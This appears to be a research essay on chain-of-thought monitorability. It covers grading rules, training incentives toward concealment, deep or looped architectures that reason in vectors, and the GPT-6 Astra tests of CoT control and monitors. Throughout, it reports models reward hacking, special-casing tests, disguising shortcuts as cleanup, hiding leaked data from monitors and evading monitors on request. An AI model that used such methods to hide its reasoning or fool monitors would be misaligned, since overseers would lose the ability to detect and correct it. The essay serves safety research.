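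Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were more legible. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek trained to make R1, almost never wrote this way, which points to RL as the cause. Reasoning also tended to become less legible on harder questions and towards the end of a long chain of thought.

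Some of the illegibility may have come from how the hosting provider ran the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, another researcher ran Jose's code for R1 on a set of science questions, using a different provider. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with Jose's 4.30. No response scored above 5, while 29.4% of Jose's had scored above 7. This casts doubt on Jose's R1 figures, but it doesn't explain the strange passages in other companies' models.

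It is also unclear whether illegible text helps the model. Accuracy fell sharply when Jose gave models only the legible parts of their CoTs, so some of the illegible text seemed to be useful. But when a model answered the same question many times, its less legible attempts were not noticeably better or worse. Jose concludes that RL probably produces some meaningful illegible reasoning, which may be no more effective than legible reasoning. If so, a developer might be able to discourage it without hurting performance much.

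DeepSeek's experience suggests that keeping reasoning readable would reduce performance somewhat. R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty for this made the text more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also mix languages, so this may be a poor example of drift. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that RL on results made models less able to alter their CoTs on instruction, which helps monitoring.

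### Hiding the reasoning from graders

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for RL that include a rule against letting automated graders see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If enforced, this rule would have prevented both companies' accidents and the quiet cheating in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

The rule doesn't prevent spillover, which Drori and colleagues found even though their reward depended only on the output. It also wouldn't have helped Yan and Hewitt's models, whose graders never read the CoT. Sullivan and Koller's result applies specifically to graders that ignore the CoT, so the rule permits drift and may make it harder to correct. A length penalty can also comply with the rule in a narrow sense, because a program can count tokens without reading them. Redwood Research thinks it very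 plausible that spillover and training on older models' outputs harm monitorability more than OpenAI's accidental grading did. It therefore thinks company staff and activists would be mistaken to focus too much on preventing training on the CoT.

The rule also has drawbacks. A grader that can't see the CoT has less evidence that an attempt was dishonest, so it may reward cheating that it would otherwise have caught. The developer gives up process supervision, which Korbak and colleagues think might make some models reason more safely. The developer also can't do what DeepSeek did and use a grader to keep the CoT in readable English.

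Developers can still read the CoT themselves and use what they learn to fix the training tasks. Anthropic did something similar after early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless measures to finish tasks during internal use. It added training tasks that penalised such behaviour and deliberately made them different from its tests. The new tasks gave no reward for completing the work, so the model had nothing to gain from misbehaving more covertly. In the earlier calculation, quiet cheating would no longer earn 0.90. Anthropic also tries not to adjust training directly against its main monitors and audits, so that they remain a fair test of the trained model.

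Korbak and colleagues warn that even this kind of repair puts some pressure on the CoT. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model. Three are honest, five cheat and reveal it in their CoTs, and two cheat without revealing it. If the developer discards the five it can catch, the share of cheaters falls from 70% to 40%, but the CoTs of the remaining cheaters don't reveal the cheating. Repeating this over many generations may select for models whose CoTs look clean.

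Some researchers now propose to grade the CoT on purpose, but to reward disclosure. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives a model prompts that contain an influence such as a hint. One grader reads the answer and decides whether it matches the outcome the influence favours. Another reads the CoT and decides whether it openly cites the influence as a reason. The reward is:

| | CoT cites the influence | CoT does not cite it |
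|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the influence | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not match | −2 | 0 |

This removes the incentive to stay quiet about an influence, and also discourages models from claiming an influence that didn't affect the answer. But it creates a new problem, because a model that follows the hint and says so earns 4, while one that ignores the hint earns 0. If a model follows the hint and cites it with probability p, its expected reward is

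4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2,

which is positive whenever p is above one third. Taken alone, this scoring would teach a model to follow hints and admit it. That might be acceptable for a harmless hint, but a developer wouldn't want to teach a model to cheat and confess.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains a model to increase the mutual information between its CoT and its output, which is how much the CoT reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do. The training does not use a monitor's verdicts, and it focuses on the cases where the CoT is least informative. This training restored useful information to CoTs that had become compressed or that models had learned to obscure, and it helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour on three safety benchmarks. The researchers have not yet tested whether these gains survive further training or pressure to evade a monitor, or whether they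 are compatible with short CoTs.

A CoT that predicts a model's output better may not help developers find the cause of that output. In Yan and Hewitt's comparison task, the CoT often ended with the scores the model was about to give, and an untrained model that read it copied them. The CoT predicted the output extremely well but rarely mentioned the preference for Gemini. A developer who trained for mutual information alone might get many CoTs like this, which show what the model will do but not why.

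It therefore seems sensible to hide the CoT from ordinary graders and test separately for the damage that this can't prevent. OpenAI says it now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. This would let it return to an earlier version of a model if the CoT becomes less informative, as Korbak and colleagues suggested in 2025. The tests would need to cover rare admissions as well as average scores, since Redwood feared that the accidental grading might have removed such admissions.

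Outsiders may soon learn more about OpenAI's training. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will work inside OpenAI for four months under an agreement signed in November 2026. The team will assess, among other things, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

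## Architectures that let models reason without text

A model's architecture determines how much reasoning it can do without writing anything, although training also affects whether it writes its reasoning down. A developer could follow every rule about grading and still lose the chain of thought (CoT) as a source of evidence by building a model that seldom needs one.

### Why an ordinary transformer has to write

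In an ordinary transformer, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only through the text the model writes. Reading a longer document gives the model more to work on at once, but doesn't let it take more steps in a row. In a three-layer model, for example, layer 3 at the last token can use something layer 2 worked out a thousand tokens earlier, which may rest on something layer 1 worked out a thousand tokens before that. This chain has only three steps, because each step has to go up a layer.

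The limit matters only for tasks that need many steps in a row, and it isn't always obvious which tasks do. If each of 1,024 numbered cards names another card, one person could find where 1,024 moves lead from card 1 by following the cards one at a time. A large team could instead work out where two moves lead from every card, combine those results to find where four moves lead, then eight, and finish in ten rounds. A transformer also does a huge amount of work in parallel, so it may need far fewer layers than a person would need steps.

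Other tasks probably have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite a 1987 result about planning when actions have partly random effects. If some widely believed conjectures are true, shallow computations can't solve this problem in general. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. This is encouraging, since many of the worst failures would involve planning. But the result is about how difficulty grows with problem size, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular plan is too long for a particular model.

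### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted a more exact measure than the number of layers, because it is unclear what should count as a layer in a new design. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for instance by adding them or taking the larger, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. For a network f with S parameters,

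Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path in C),

where C must compute f, and its size may grow only polynomially with S. Taking the minimum means that the card puzzle counts as ten rounds and not as 1,024 moves. The limit on size rules out an absurd shortcut, which is a giant table listing the right output for every possible input.

The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as the tokens of the prompt, the CoT and the answer. For each readable point u, let f_u be the function that computes u from the nearest readable points before it. Then

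opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(f_u).

In an ordinary reasoning model, the count of opaque serial depth restarts at every token. A 10,000-token CoT may contain a very long computation, but its opaque serial depth is still only that of one forward pass.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually intractable, so the researchers write down one circuit that works and use its depth as an upper bound. Much of the depth comes from adding up long lists. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds, and adding n numbers takes log₂ n, rounded up. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, represents each token by 1,152 numbers, so a sum over them takes 11 rounds. Most of its layers have a depth of 169, and the whole model, reading T tokens, has a depth of at most

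4,370 + 8 × log₂ T.

Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 8. At the greatest length each model supports, the bounds are:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Developers can evidently make ordinary transformers much bigger without making them much deeper.

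The researchers also wrote software that takes seconds to estimate the bound, though its estimates are about 28% higher than their hand calculations. They tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 11 billion active parameters, and the software estimated a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than others, but their example had only 28 layers, which accounts for much of the difference.

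The measure depends heavily on which points in the model's computation count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether someone who sees only a given point can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to count a point as readable if it was trained to imitate human text and has been under little pressure to do anything else. They admit that both involve judgement.

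Redwood Research has proposed a stricter method called NLS depth. A point counts as readable if it outputs tokens that got their meaning from pre-training and nobody has since changed the model to use those tokens for another kind of data. The basic operation is also more powerful, since it can be any function of two 32-bit numbers. By this method, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's figure for the same model. The two methods differ by more than the factor of two that Pachocki gave for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4, so a comparison between models has to use the same method for both.

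A developer can work out NLS depth before training begins, when the design is still easy to change. The drawback is that a garbled CoT still counts as readable if ordinary training made it garbled. NLS depth therefore measures how much a model could compute between tokens, not whether anyone can understand the tokens.

The measure can also overstate how much a model could reason without text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, scores unusually high because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalising routines, which add 12,200 to the total. Each routine handles just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly contain a plan. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in its definition. The flaw matters less for the designs that cause most concern, where the increase could be a hundredfold or more.

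Leaving out the slow-growing logarithms, depth grows as follows:

| Design | What carries results to the next step | Depth grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Tokens | Layers |
| Looped transformer | Tokens, after several runs through the layers | Layers × loops |
| Recurrent blocks that read one token at a time | Tokens and a hidden state | Layers + tokens |
| Vectors fed back in place of words | Vectors | Layers × reasoning steps |
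| Memory made of stored vectors | Vectors, possibly from earlier tasks | How often the model uses its memory |

Some recurrent blocks are less worrying than the table suggests, because a mathematically equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel. The open model Kimi K3 uses such blocks, and Redwood Research finds it only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

### Feeding vectors back in place of words

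In December 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method from Meta that lets a model reason without writing text. At the end of a forward pass, an ordinary model uses the vector (a long list of numbers) from its top layer only to choose the next token. Coconut feeds that vector back into the bottom layer instead of choosing a token. The model can do this many times before it writes its answer.

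A vector can hold far more information than a token. In Gemma 3 1B, a token is one of 262,144 possibilities, which is 18 bits. The vector has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, about a thousand times as much. A model wouldn't use all of this capacity, but it would no longer have to choose one token before continuing.

This greatly increases depth, because no readable point interrupts the reasoning. If Gemma 3 1B took 1,000 steps this way, its NLS depth would rise from 1,954 to almost two million. Redwood Research found no open model with a written CoT whose depth exceeded 17,000.

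Training could also push the vectors away from anything a person could put into words. It can adjust vectors slightly, across many steps at once, to make them more useful to the next forward pass, and these changes needn't correspond to any human concept. With written tokens, training can make useful ones more likely but can't adjust them slightly, because the software's choice of each token interrupts the training signal.

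The invented coding agent would then never write "Only these twenty tests count, so I'll hard-code the four." The action log would still contain the four special cases, but the engineer would have only a series of vectors to work out whether the agent was taking a shortcut or responding to contradictory documentation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count such vectors as unreadable when calculating depth, but they leave open whether people could learn to read them, perhaps by checking which tokens each one most resembles.

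One intermediate design feeds back a blend of several likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call this readable, since the ingredients are ordinary tokens and one study found that only a few lines of reasoning mattered at a time. Redwood Research would not, because blended word vectors don't appear in pre-training. The same model could therefore count as shallow by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' standard and extremely deep by Redwood's.

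The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, writes an ordinary token at each step but also passes the top layer's vector to the next step. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, reports that a version with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy. This reduction disappeared once the researchers had trained the model to follow instructions. Such a model's chain of thought would look normal in the developer's records, even though the model could do much of its reasoning through the vectors passed between steps.

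### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth is a milder change, because the model still has to write a token after a limited number of loops. The idea goes back to a 2018 design, the Universal Transformer. Geiping and colleagues' model stores only eight layers, but with 32 loops each token passes through 132 in sequence, more than GPT-3's 96. (This slightly understates the work, because each loop begins with a small extra step that mixes the original input back in.)

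In October 2025, ByteDance researchers introduced Ouro, a family of small models pre-trained with looping. Ouro repeats the entire stack of layers, as does Nanbeige4.2-3B, another small open model.

| Model | Layers stored | Usual or example setting | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' model | 8 | 4 of the 8 layers, 32 times | 132 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | All layers, 4 times | 96 |
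| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | All layers, 4 times | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | All layers, twice | 44 |

Looping saves the memory needed to store the layers, but running 22 layers twice takes about as much computing as running 44 separate layers. Estimates of how much computing looped models save depend on the comparison. Kahn cited savings of 50% to 90%, but Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026, in which looped and ordinary models had about the same number of parameters, computing per token and memory for earlier tokens. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same quality. This would still matter to a company that spends billions on training, but it is a weaker reason to abandon ordinary designs.

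Extra loops also stop helping at different points. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, scores on a common-sense benchmark levelled off after about eight loops, while mathematics and coding scores kept improving. Nanbeige's developers tried a third loop and decided that the small improvement did not justify slower and less stable training. Another study found that looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much knowledge the model could store.

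### Ouro with four, six and eight loops

Researchers can deepen Ouro's computation by increasing the number of loops, without changing anything else in the model. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran two Ouro models at their usual four loops and then at six and eight.

In five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and in the other three it included a condition the model should take into account. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, read the CoT and judged whether it openly used the guess or condition to reach the answer. The score adjusts for correct answers the model might have reached anyway, much as Bürger and colleagues' score does. The researchers kept only questions where the guess or condition helped at all three settings.

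These are the scores in the standard setting, where nobody told the model to hide anything:

| Task | Ouro-2.6B at 4 / 6 / 8 loops | Ouro-1.4B at 4 / 6 / 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Law (condition) | 100 / 100 / 99 | 99 / 100 / 100 |
| Knowledge (condition) | 99 / 98 / 98 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Preference (condition) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Health (guess) | 55 / 66 / 62 | 36 / 48 / 59 |
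| Safety (guess) | 28 / 35 / 38 | 38 / 36 / 31 |
| Engineering (guess) | 56 / 57 / 56 | 71 / 63 / 64 |
| Logic (guess) | 73 / 76 / 71 | 75 / 71 / 65 |
| Science (guess) | 66 / 46 / 50 | 50 / 44 / 33 |
| Average | 72 / 72 / 72 | 71 / 70 / 69 |

Doubling the loops had little effect on average. Science was the clearest exception, falling about 16 points in both models. Logic, engineering and safety fell by 7 to 11 points in the smaller model, but in the larger one, logic and engineering barely changed and safety rose. Health rose in both. The three tasks with a condition stayed near 100, perhaps because a model has an obvious reason to discuss a condition, while it can more easily use a guess without mentioning it.

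Scores fell more when the prompt told the model to conceal what had influenced it. The smaller model's score then fell from 78 to 42 on logic, from 41 to 24 on science and from 54 to 44 on engineering. One logic puzzle fits these scores, though it is only a single example. The CoT referred to the user's guess repeatedly at four loops, used it only as a check at six, and didn't mention it at eight. Extra loops may therefore make it easier for a model to conceal something when it has a reason to, even if they have little effect otherwise.

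Wang and colleagues looked for simpler explanations. The CoTs did not generally get shorter with more loops, and neither changes in their length nor changes in the models' accuracy significantly tracked changes in the score. In the smaller model, the final answers alone became much less revealing on the law and preference tasks while the CoTs remained almost perfectly revealing, so the extra loops made the CoT more valuable to a monitor on those tasks.

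I would not read too much into any single row of the table, since each question had only four attempts and the logic task began with just 50 questions. Eight loops is also an unusual setting for Ouro. The experiment shows what happens when someone raises the number of loops on a finished model. A model trained with eight loops from the start might learn to use them better and so write even less.

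The researchers also compared Nanbeige, which has two loops, to six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Nanbeige averaged 81% in the standard setting, and the others averaged between 67% and 77%. This is some evidence against the idea that a looped model must be hard to monitor, but it can't show that looping is harmless, because the models also differ in their training data and in many other ways.

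### How deep Astra might be

OpenAI has not confirmed The Information's report that Astra has loops. Raschka thinks the report is very likely true, partly because looping has performed well in published research. He notes that Pachocki's factor of two would also fit a model with more layers and no loops. For example, if GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented figure), Astra could have up to 200 separate layers, or 50 layers run four times.

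How reassuring the factor of two is depends partly on the choice of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, as the baseline. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. On the other hand, Redwood Research also estimates that ordinary growth in training would deepen models by about 22% a year. Over the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra, that comes to

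1.22^3.5 ≈ 2.

So Astra may be no deeper than an ordinary transformer would have become on that trend, although open models have deepened little since GPT-4. Either way, the increase is tiny compared with what Coconut would allow.

A more technical objection is that the number of loops may not limit the depth at all. To avoid repeating work, a transformer caches some of the numbers it computes for earlier tokens and uses them when processing later ones. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own part of the cache, so a low layer never receives a higher layer's results. A looped model can also give each loop its own part, but this takes a lot of memory. Geiping and colleagues describe a way to save some memory by having loops share parts of the cache.

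Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has room in its cache for the results of five. The sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored, the seventh overwrites the second, and so on. When the next token begins its first loop, it reads results from the previous token's sixth loop. Each token can therefore start about five loops further into the computation than the previous one did. Over 1,000 tokens, this could produce a chain of about 5,000 loops, though no token goes through more than ten. The 1,000 tokens the model writes could all be filler. Geiping and colleagues recognise that sharing the cache this way makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

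Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra shares its cache in this way. Nanbeige's developers tried a form of sharing and found the model did worse, so they gave each loop its own part of the cache. Pachocki's statement would rule out such a chain if he meant the depth of computation over a whole response, but not if he meant the depth for each token. Opaque serial depth avoids this ambiguity because it follows every path back to the nearest readable point, including paths through the cache.

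Raschka doubts that loops are a major cause of shorter or less informative CoTs. He points out that more capable models have always needed less text. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to do about equally well, and he questions whether that makes Sol so much less interpretable. He thinks a capable model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

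This is a good reason not to blame loops for every short CoT, but a short CoT may still make a model harder to monitor. In OpenAI's experiment with models of different sizes, a small model that thought at length was easier to monitor than an equally capable large one that thought briefly. Sol may well be harder to monitor than Luna, even without loops. Backtracking is also useful evidence. If a model writes down that it considered cheating and rejected the idea, the developer learns something that a more direct CoT would have left out.

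OpenAI could separate the two explanations for Astra's lower monitorability by repeating the Ouro experiment on its own models. It would run one model with different numbers of loops, adjust the length of the CoT until the versions were about equally capable, and compare how well a monitor did on each. If Astra has loops, OpenAI is the only organisation that could do this.

### Keeping text as the only channel

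A developer who wants some of the benefits of looping can limit it. Limiting the number of layers run in sequence would work better than limiting the number of loops, since four loops of 30 layers and two loops of 60 both run 120 layers. The limit should also apply during training, because if a model has learned to use many loops, someone could restore them by changing one setting. It would have to forbid cache sharing that lets depth build up from token to token. Nanbeige lost little performance with a limit of two loops. Geiping and colleagues' results suggest that a limit would reduce performance more in mathematics and coding, which are among the abilities companies most want to improve.

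Developers could let a model run more loops and inspect its vectors after each one. A model that has learned to work with varying numbers of loops can turn its vector into a token after any of them, so developers could record these drafts. But probing the vectors may not reveal the model's reasoning. In Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing*, a recurrent model with only 2.3 million parameters learned a task in which the input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes performed perfectly at every loop, but so did probes on the model before it had learned the task and probes that saw only the input. The probes may have been detecting the leak in the prompt, so their performance did not show that the loops revealed anything about the model's reasoning. Results from a model this small are weak evidence of what probes could find in a large one, but any such monitor would need to be compared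 with the same two kinds of probe.

It seems safer to require that results pass between steps only as text. Suppose a coding agent works on a project for a week and leaves itself notes every evening. If the notes are in English, an engineer can read them, and the opaque serial depth of the week's work is still that of one forward pass. If the agent saves vectors instead, by Friday it may be acting on reasoning that has developed since Monday and that no one can read.

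Redwood Research warns that once a company has models that reason at length in vectors, it may be very easy to let them send vectors to one another. It suggests that such a company should at least keep communication between agents in text. An engineer could then still see what one agent had asked another to do, even without knowing how either had reached its decision. Redwood Research also suggests tracking the total computation that agents do together without text between them, because measuring only the longest chain of reasoning without text doesn't capture the whole danger. A hundred agents working in parallel can do a hundred times as much unreadable computation as one agent without making that chain any longer.

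Text diffusion models draft a whole passage and revise it repeatedly, and their depth depends on what they pass from one draft to the next. LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens, so their depth is low by both definitions. DiffusionGemma also passes vectors, which makes it deep by Redwood Research's count. Even drafts made entirely of text can be hard to follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives it as 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

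A text channel is also useless if the text only encodes vectors. A developer could train one network to turn a model's internal numbers into long English passages, and another to turn the passages back into numbers. All the information would pass through English, but the English would work as a code. Redwood Research's definition therefore covers how the developer trained the model as well as what the model writes.

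Anthropic looked for hidden meanings in Mythos Preview's wording by paraphrasing its reasoning on mathematics problems. A stricter test would have another model reword the reasoning after every step or every few steps. Such frequent rewording makes the cache useless and the model much more expensive to run, so a developer might reserve it for spot checks or especially sensitive work. Occasional rewording would be cheaper but much weaker, because the model could complete a hidden calculation between rewordings and then give the result in plain English.

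## How much visibility was lost between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra still writes out a chain of thought (CoT), but a monitor can learn less from it than from the CoTs of models a year earlier. The first sign of this change came from tests of CoT controllability, which measure how often a model can follow instructions to change its CoT while still doing the task. A model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also be able to reshape it to hide something from a monitor.

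### Low controllability in early 2026

In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities released CoT-Control, a collection of more than 13,000 tasks that measure controllability. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the CoT. The problems cover science, general knowledge, tool use and programming. The instructions include using only lowercase letters, adding a given word to every sentence, and avoiding certain words relevant to the problem, such as "chromosome" in a genetics question. Avoiding relevant words comes closest to what a model would need to do to hide a plan. The score is the share of CoTs that follow the instruction.

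The researchers tested 13 models, and none that OpenAI counted as a current frontier model scored above 15.4%. The models understood the task, since they followed such instructions in their final outputs 37.8% to 69.3% of the time, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.2, which had to avoid the word "XOR", noticed in its CoT that it had already used the word, then used it four more times.

Larger open models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought (CoTs), and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Control was slightly higher on easy tasks. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a post about the study, suggests that a model can solve an easy task without a CoT, so it can write anything there.

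In the most encouraging result, the controllability of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics. If other models behaved the same way, developers could do more RL without making CoTs easier to manipulate. Telling models that somebody was monitoring them raised their controllability scores by at most four percentage points. Prompts optimised to increase control worked poorly on new kinds of instruction.

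OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It promised to report controllability in future system cards. The GPT-5.4 Thinking system card was the first to include it. The model controlled 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

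A month later, METR (2026) found that fine-tuning models on a similar test, ReasonIF, raised their CoT-Control scores by 5.9% on average. The increase was still 5.0% when METR excluded the one type of instruction that closely resembled one in ReasonIF. The effect was small, but it suggested that models lacked control partly because nobody had trained them in it.

### The reversal with Astra

By September, the scores had changed completely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results for CoTs between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

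| Model | CoTs controlled | Odds of control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 0.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.56 |

The last column gives the odds, p / (1 − p), which is the number of successes for each failure. Odds are arguably a fairer measure of change than percentage points, because a score near zero has little room to move in percentage points. The odds rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra, although the second increase is about three times as large as the first in percentage points. Measured by odds, about half of the loss came before Astra, so any explanation that begins with Astra would miss that half.

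OpenAI compares chains of thought of similar length because long ones are harder to control and Astra tends to write short ones. This comparison may still understate Astra's lead in control, because Astra may write a thousand tokens only on harder questions than those on which Sol writes that many, and models have less control on harder questions.

Astra scored higher on all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction. In one example, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its CoT discussing whether and how to comply, and failed. Sol wrote mostly symbols, apparently to avoid letters it would have to alternate. Astra wrote its entire solution in alternating letters. In another example, the models had to name an official without thinking about the question in the CoT. Astra described sunlight on a wooden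 desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

The second example would worry a developer more, because the CoT is unrelated to the answer. But remembering a name takes little or no reasoning, so the example does not show that Astra could do a long calculation while its CoT only described a desk.

AISI also tested controllability before the release. Astra followed the constraint in 93% of its samples, compared with 48% for Sol. These scores are much higher than OpenAI's, so the two tests probably differ in difficulty or in the length of the CoTs, but Astra showed more control than Sol in both. AISI found that Astra's control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

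### What monitors could and could not detect

Controllability is only an indirect sign of trouble, since a model that could disguise its reasoning might never do so. OpenAI therefore also tested how well a monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could work out what Astra had done. It gave the monitor one of three views:

- the CoT alone
- the action log alone
- both together, which is what OpenAI's monitors see in real use

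OpenAI used the test suite it introduced in December 2025, with three later additions, and again scored the monitor by G-mean². When the monitor saw only the CoT, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most CoT lengths, though the gap narrowed as the CoTs got longer. It also scored lower on Astra for most lengths when it saw both the CoT and the actions, but higher when it saw only the actions.

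The results with the CoT-only monitor varied between tasks:

| Task | Astra compared with Sol | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions that include a patient's opinion | Lower, even with long CoTs | The opinion affects the answer, but the CoT gives independent-looking reasons |
| Destructive actions | Lower, even with long CoTs | The same |
| Health questions with missing evidence | Lower, but the gap largely closes with long CoTs | Short or empty CoTs |
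| SHADE-Arena (secret side tasks) | Lower, but the gap largely closes with long CoTs | Mostly short or empty CoTs |
| Impossible coding tasks | Lower with short CoTs, slightly higher with long ones | Milder wording from Astra; false alarms about Sol |
| Asking for confirmation before acting | Slightly higher with long CoTs | Too few cases, and errors in the test |

The coding result is most relevant to the invented agent that special-cased its tests. Sol tended to write explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI says this is consistent with more motivated reasoning, but doesn't treat it as proof that Astra was hiding anything. An engineer who searched the CoTs for words like "bypass" or "hard-code" would miss more of Astra's shortcuts than Sol's.

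Most of the overall loss came from CoTs that were short or empty. How large it looks therefore depends on whether the comparison holds length or effort constant. Suppose that at medium effort Sol writes 2,000 tokens and scores 0.80, while Astra writes 500 and scores 0.50. If Astra would score 0.75 with 2,000 tokens, the total loss of 0.30 divides into

- 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 from writing less
- 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 from writing less informatively

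(These numbers are invented.) The second figure is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to know whether Astra's sentences are less honest. The full 0.30 matters to a developer who has to monitor the model at medium effort, where Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every task.

The higher score for actions alone only partly reflects a real improvement in transparency. On two tasks, the patient's opinion and a set of science questions with an encoded hint, Astra more often stated in its final answers what had influenced them. In SHADE-Arena, though, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding. Both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Sol used subtle methods such as acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous blocks of code in a web page. OpenAI found no sign that Astra had been less willing to conceal the leak. A later model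 that hid things as well as Sol would lose this advantage.

Some of these comparisons rest on very few cases. On the confirmation task, a difference between the models in the action-only test came mostly from two runs in which the monitor misinterpreted Sol. OpenAI excluded results from such tests only if they had fewer than three positive cases. Using Sol as the monitor may also have affected the results, since it might interpret its own style of reasoning more easily than Astra's. A second monitor from another model family would help test this.

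When OpenAI prompted Astra to evade monitors, the model succeeded considerably more often than Sol, though apparently not on tasks it could do only by reasoning in writing.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model misbehaved less. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company says that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The number of flags depends on how often the model misbehaves and on how often the monitor notices:

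flags ≈ tasks × rate of misbehaviour × share detected

Ignoring false alarms, a fall in the monitor's detection rate from 80% to 40% would have halved the flags even if behaviour had not improved. A fall that large seems unlikely for serious misbehaviour, which OpenAI says a monitor can often recognise from the actions alone. But if the monitor in the simulation relied partly on the CoT, some of the drop in flags may reflect the lost monitorability.

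### Mathematics without a chain of thought

AISI also tested how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve with no CoT. It used competition problems to estimate a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is an increase of 30.9 / 3.6 ≈ 8.6 times, or about three doublings, between one flagship model and the next. By Pachocki's argument, CoT monitoring offers no protection against whatever a model can do without a CoT. Sol would usually have needed to write something down to do mathematical reasoning that takes a person ten minutes, but Astra could often do it without a CoT.

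AISI warns that contamination may have inflated the estimate. Competition problems and their solutions circulate widely online, so Astra may have seen some of them in training and remembered the answers. Suppose that Astra could really solve only 20% of problems that take a person half an hour. It would still get half of them right if it had memorised three in eight:

0.375 + 0.625 × 0.20 = 0.50

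That would be a lot of memorisation, and Sol probably memorised some answers too. A smaller amount could still have lengthened the horizon noticeably. OpenAI also found that, with reasoning turned off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that required an immediate number and left no room to write out intermediate steps. This makes it less likely that contamination explains the whole increase, but doesn't give a better estimate of its size.

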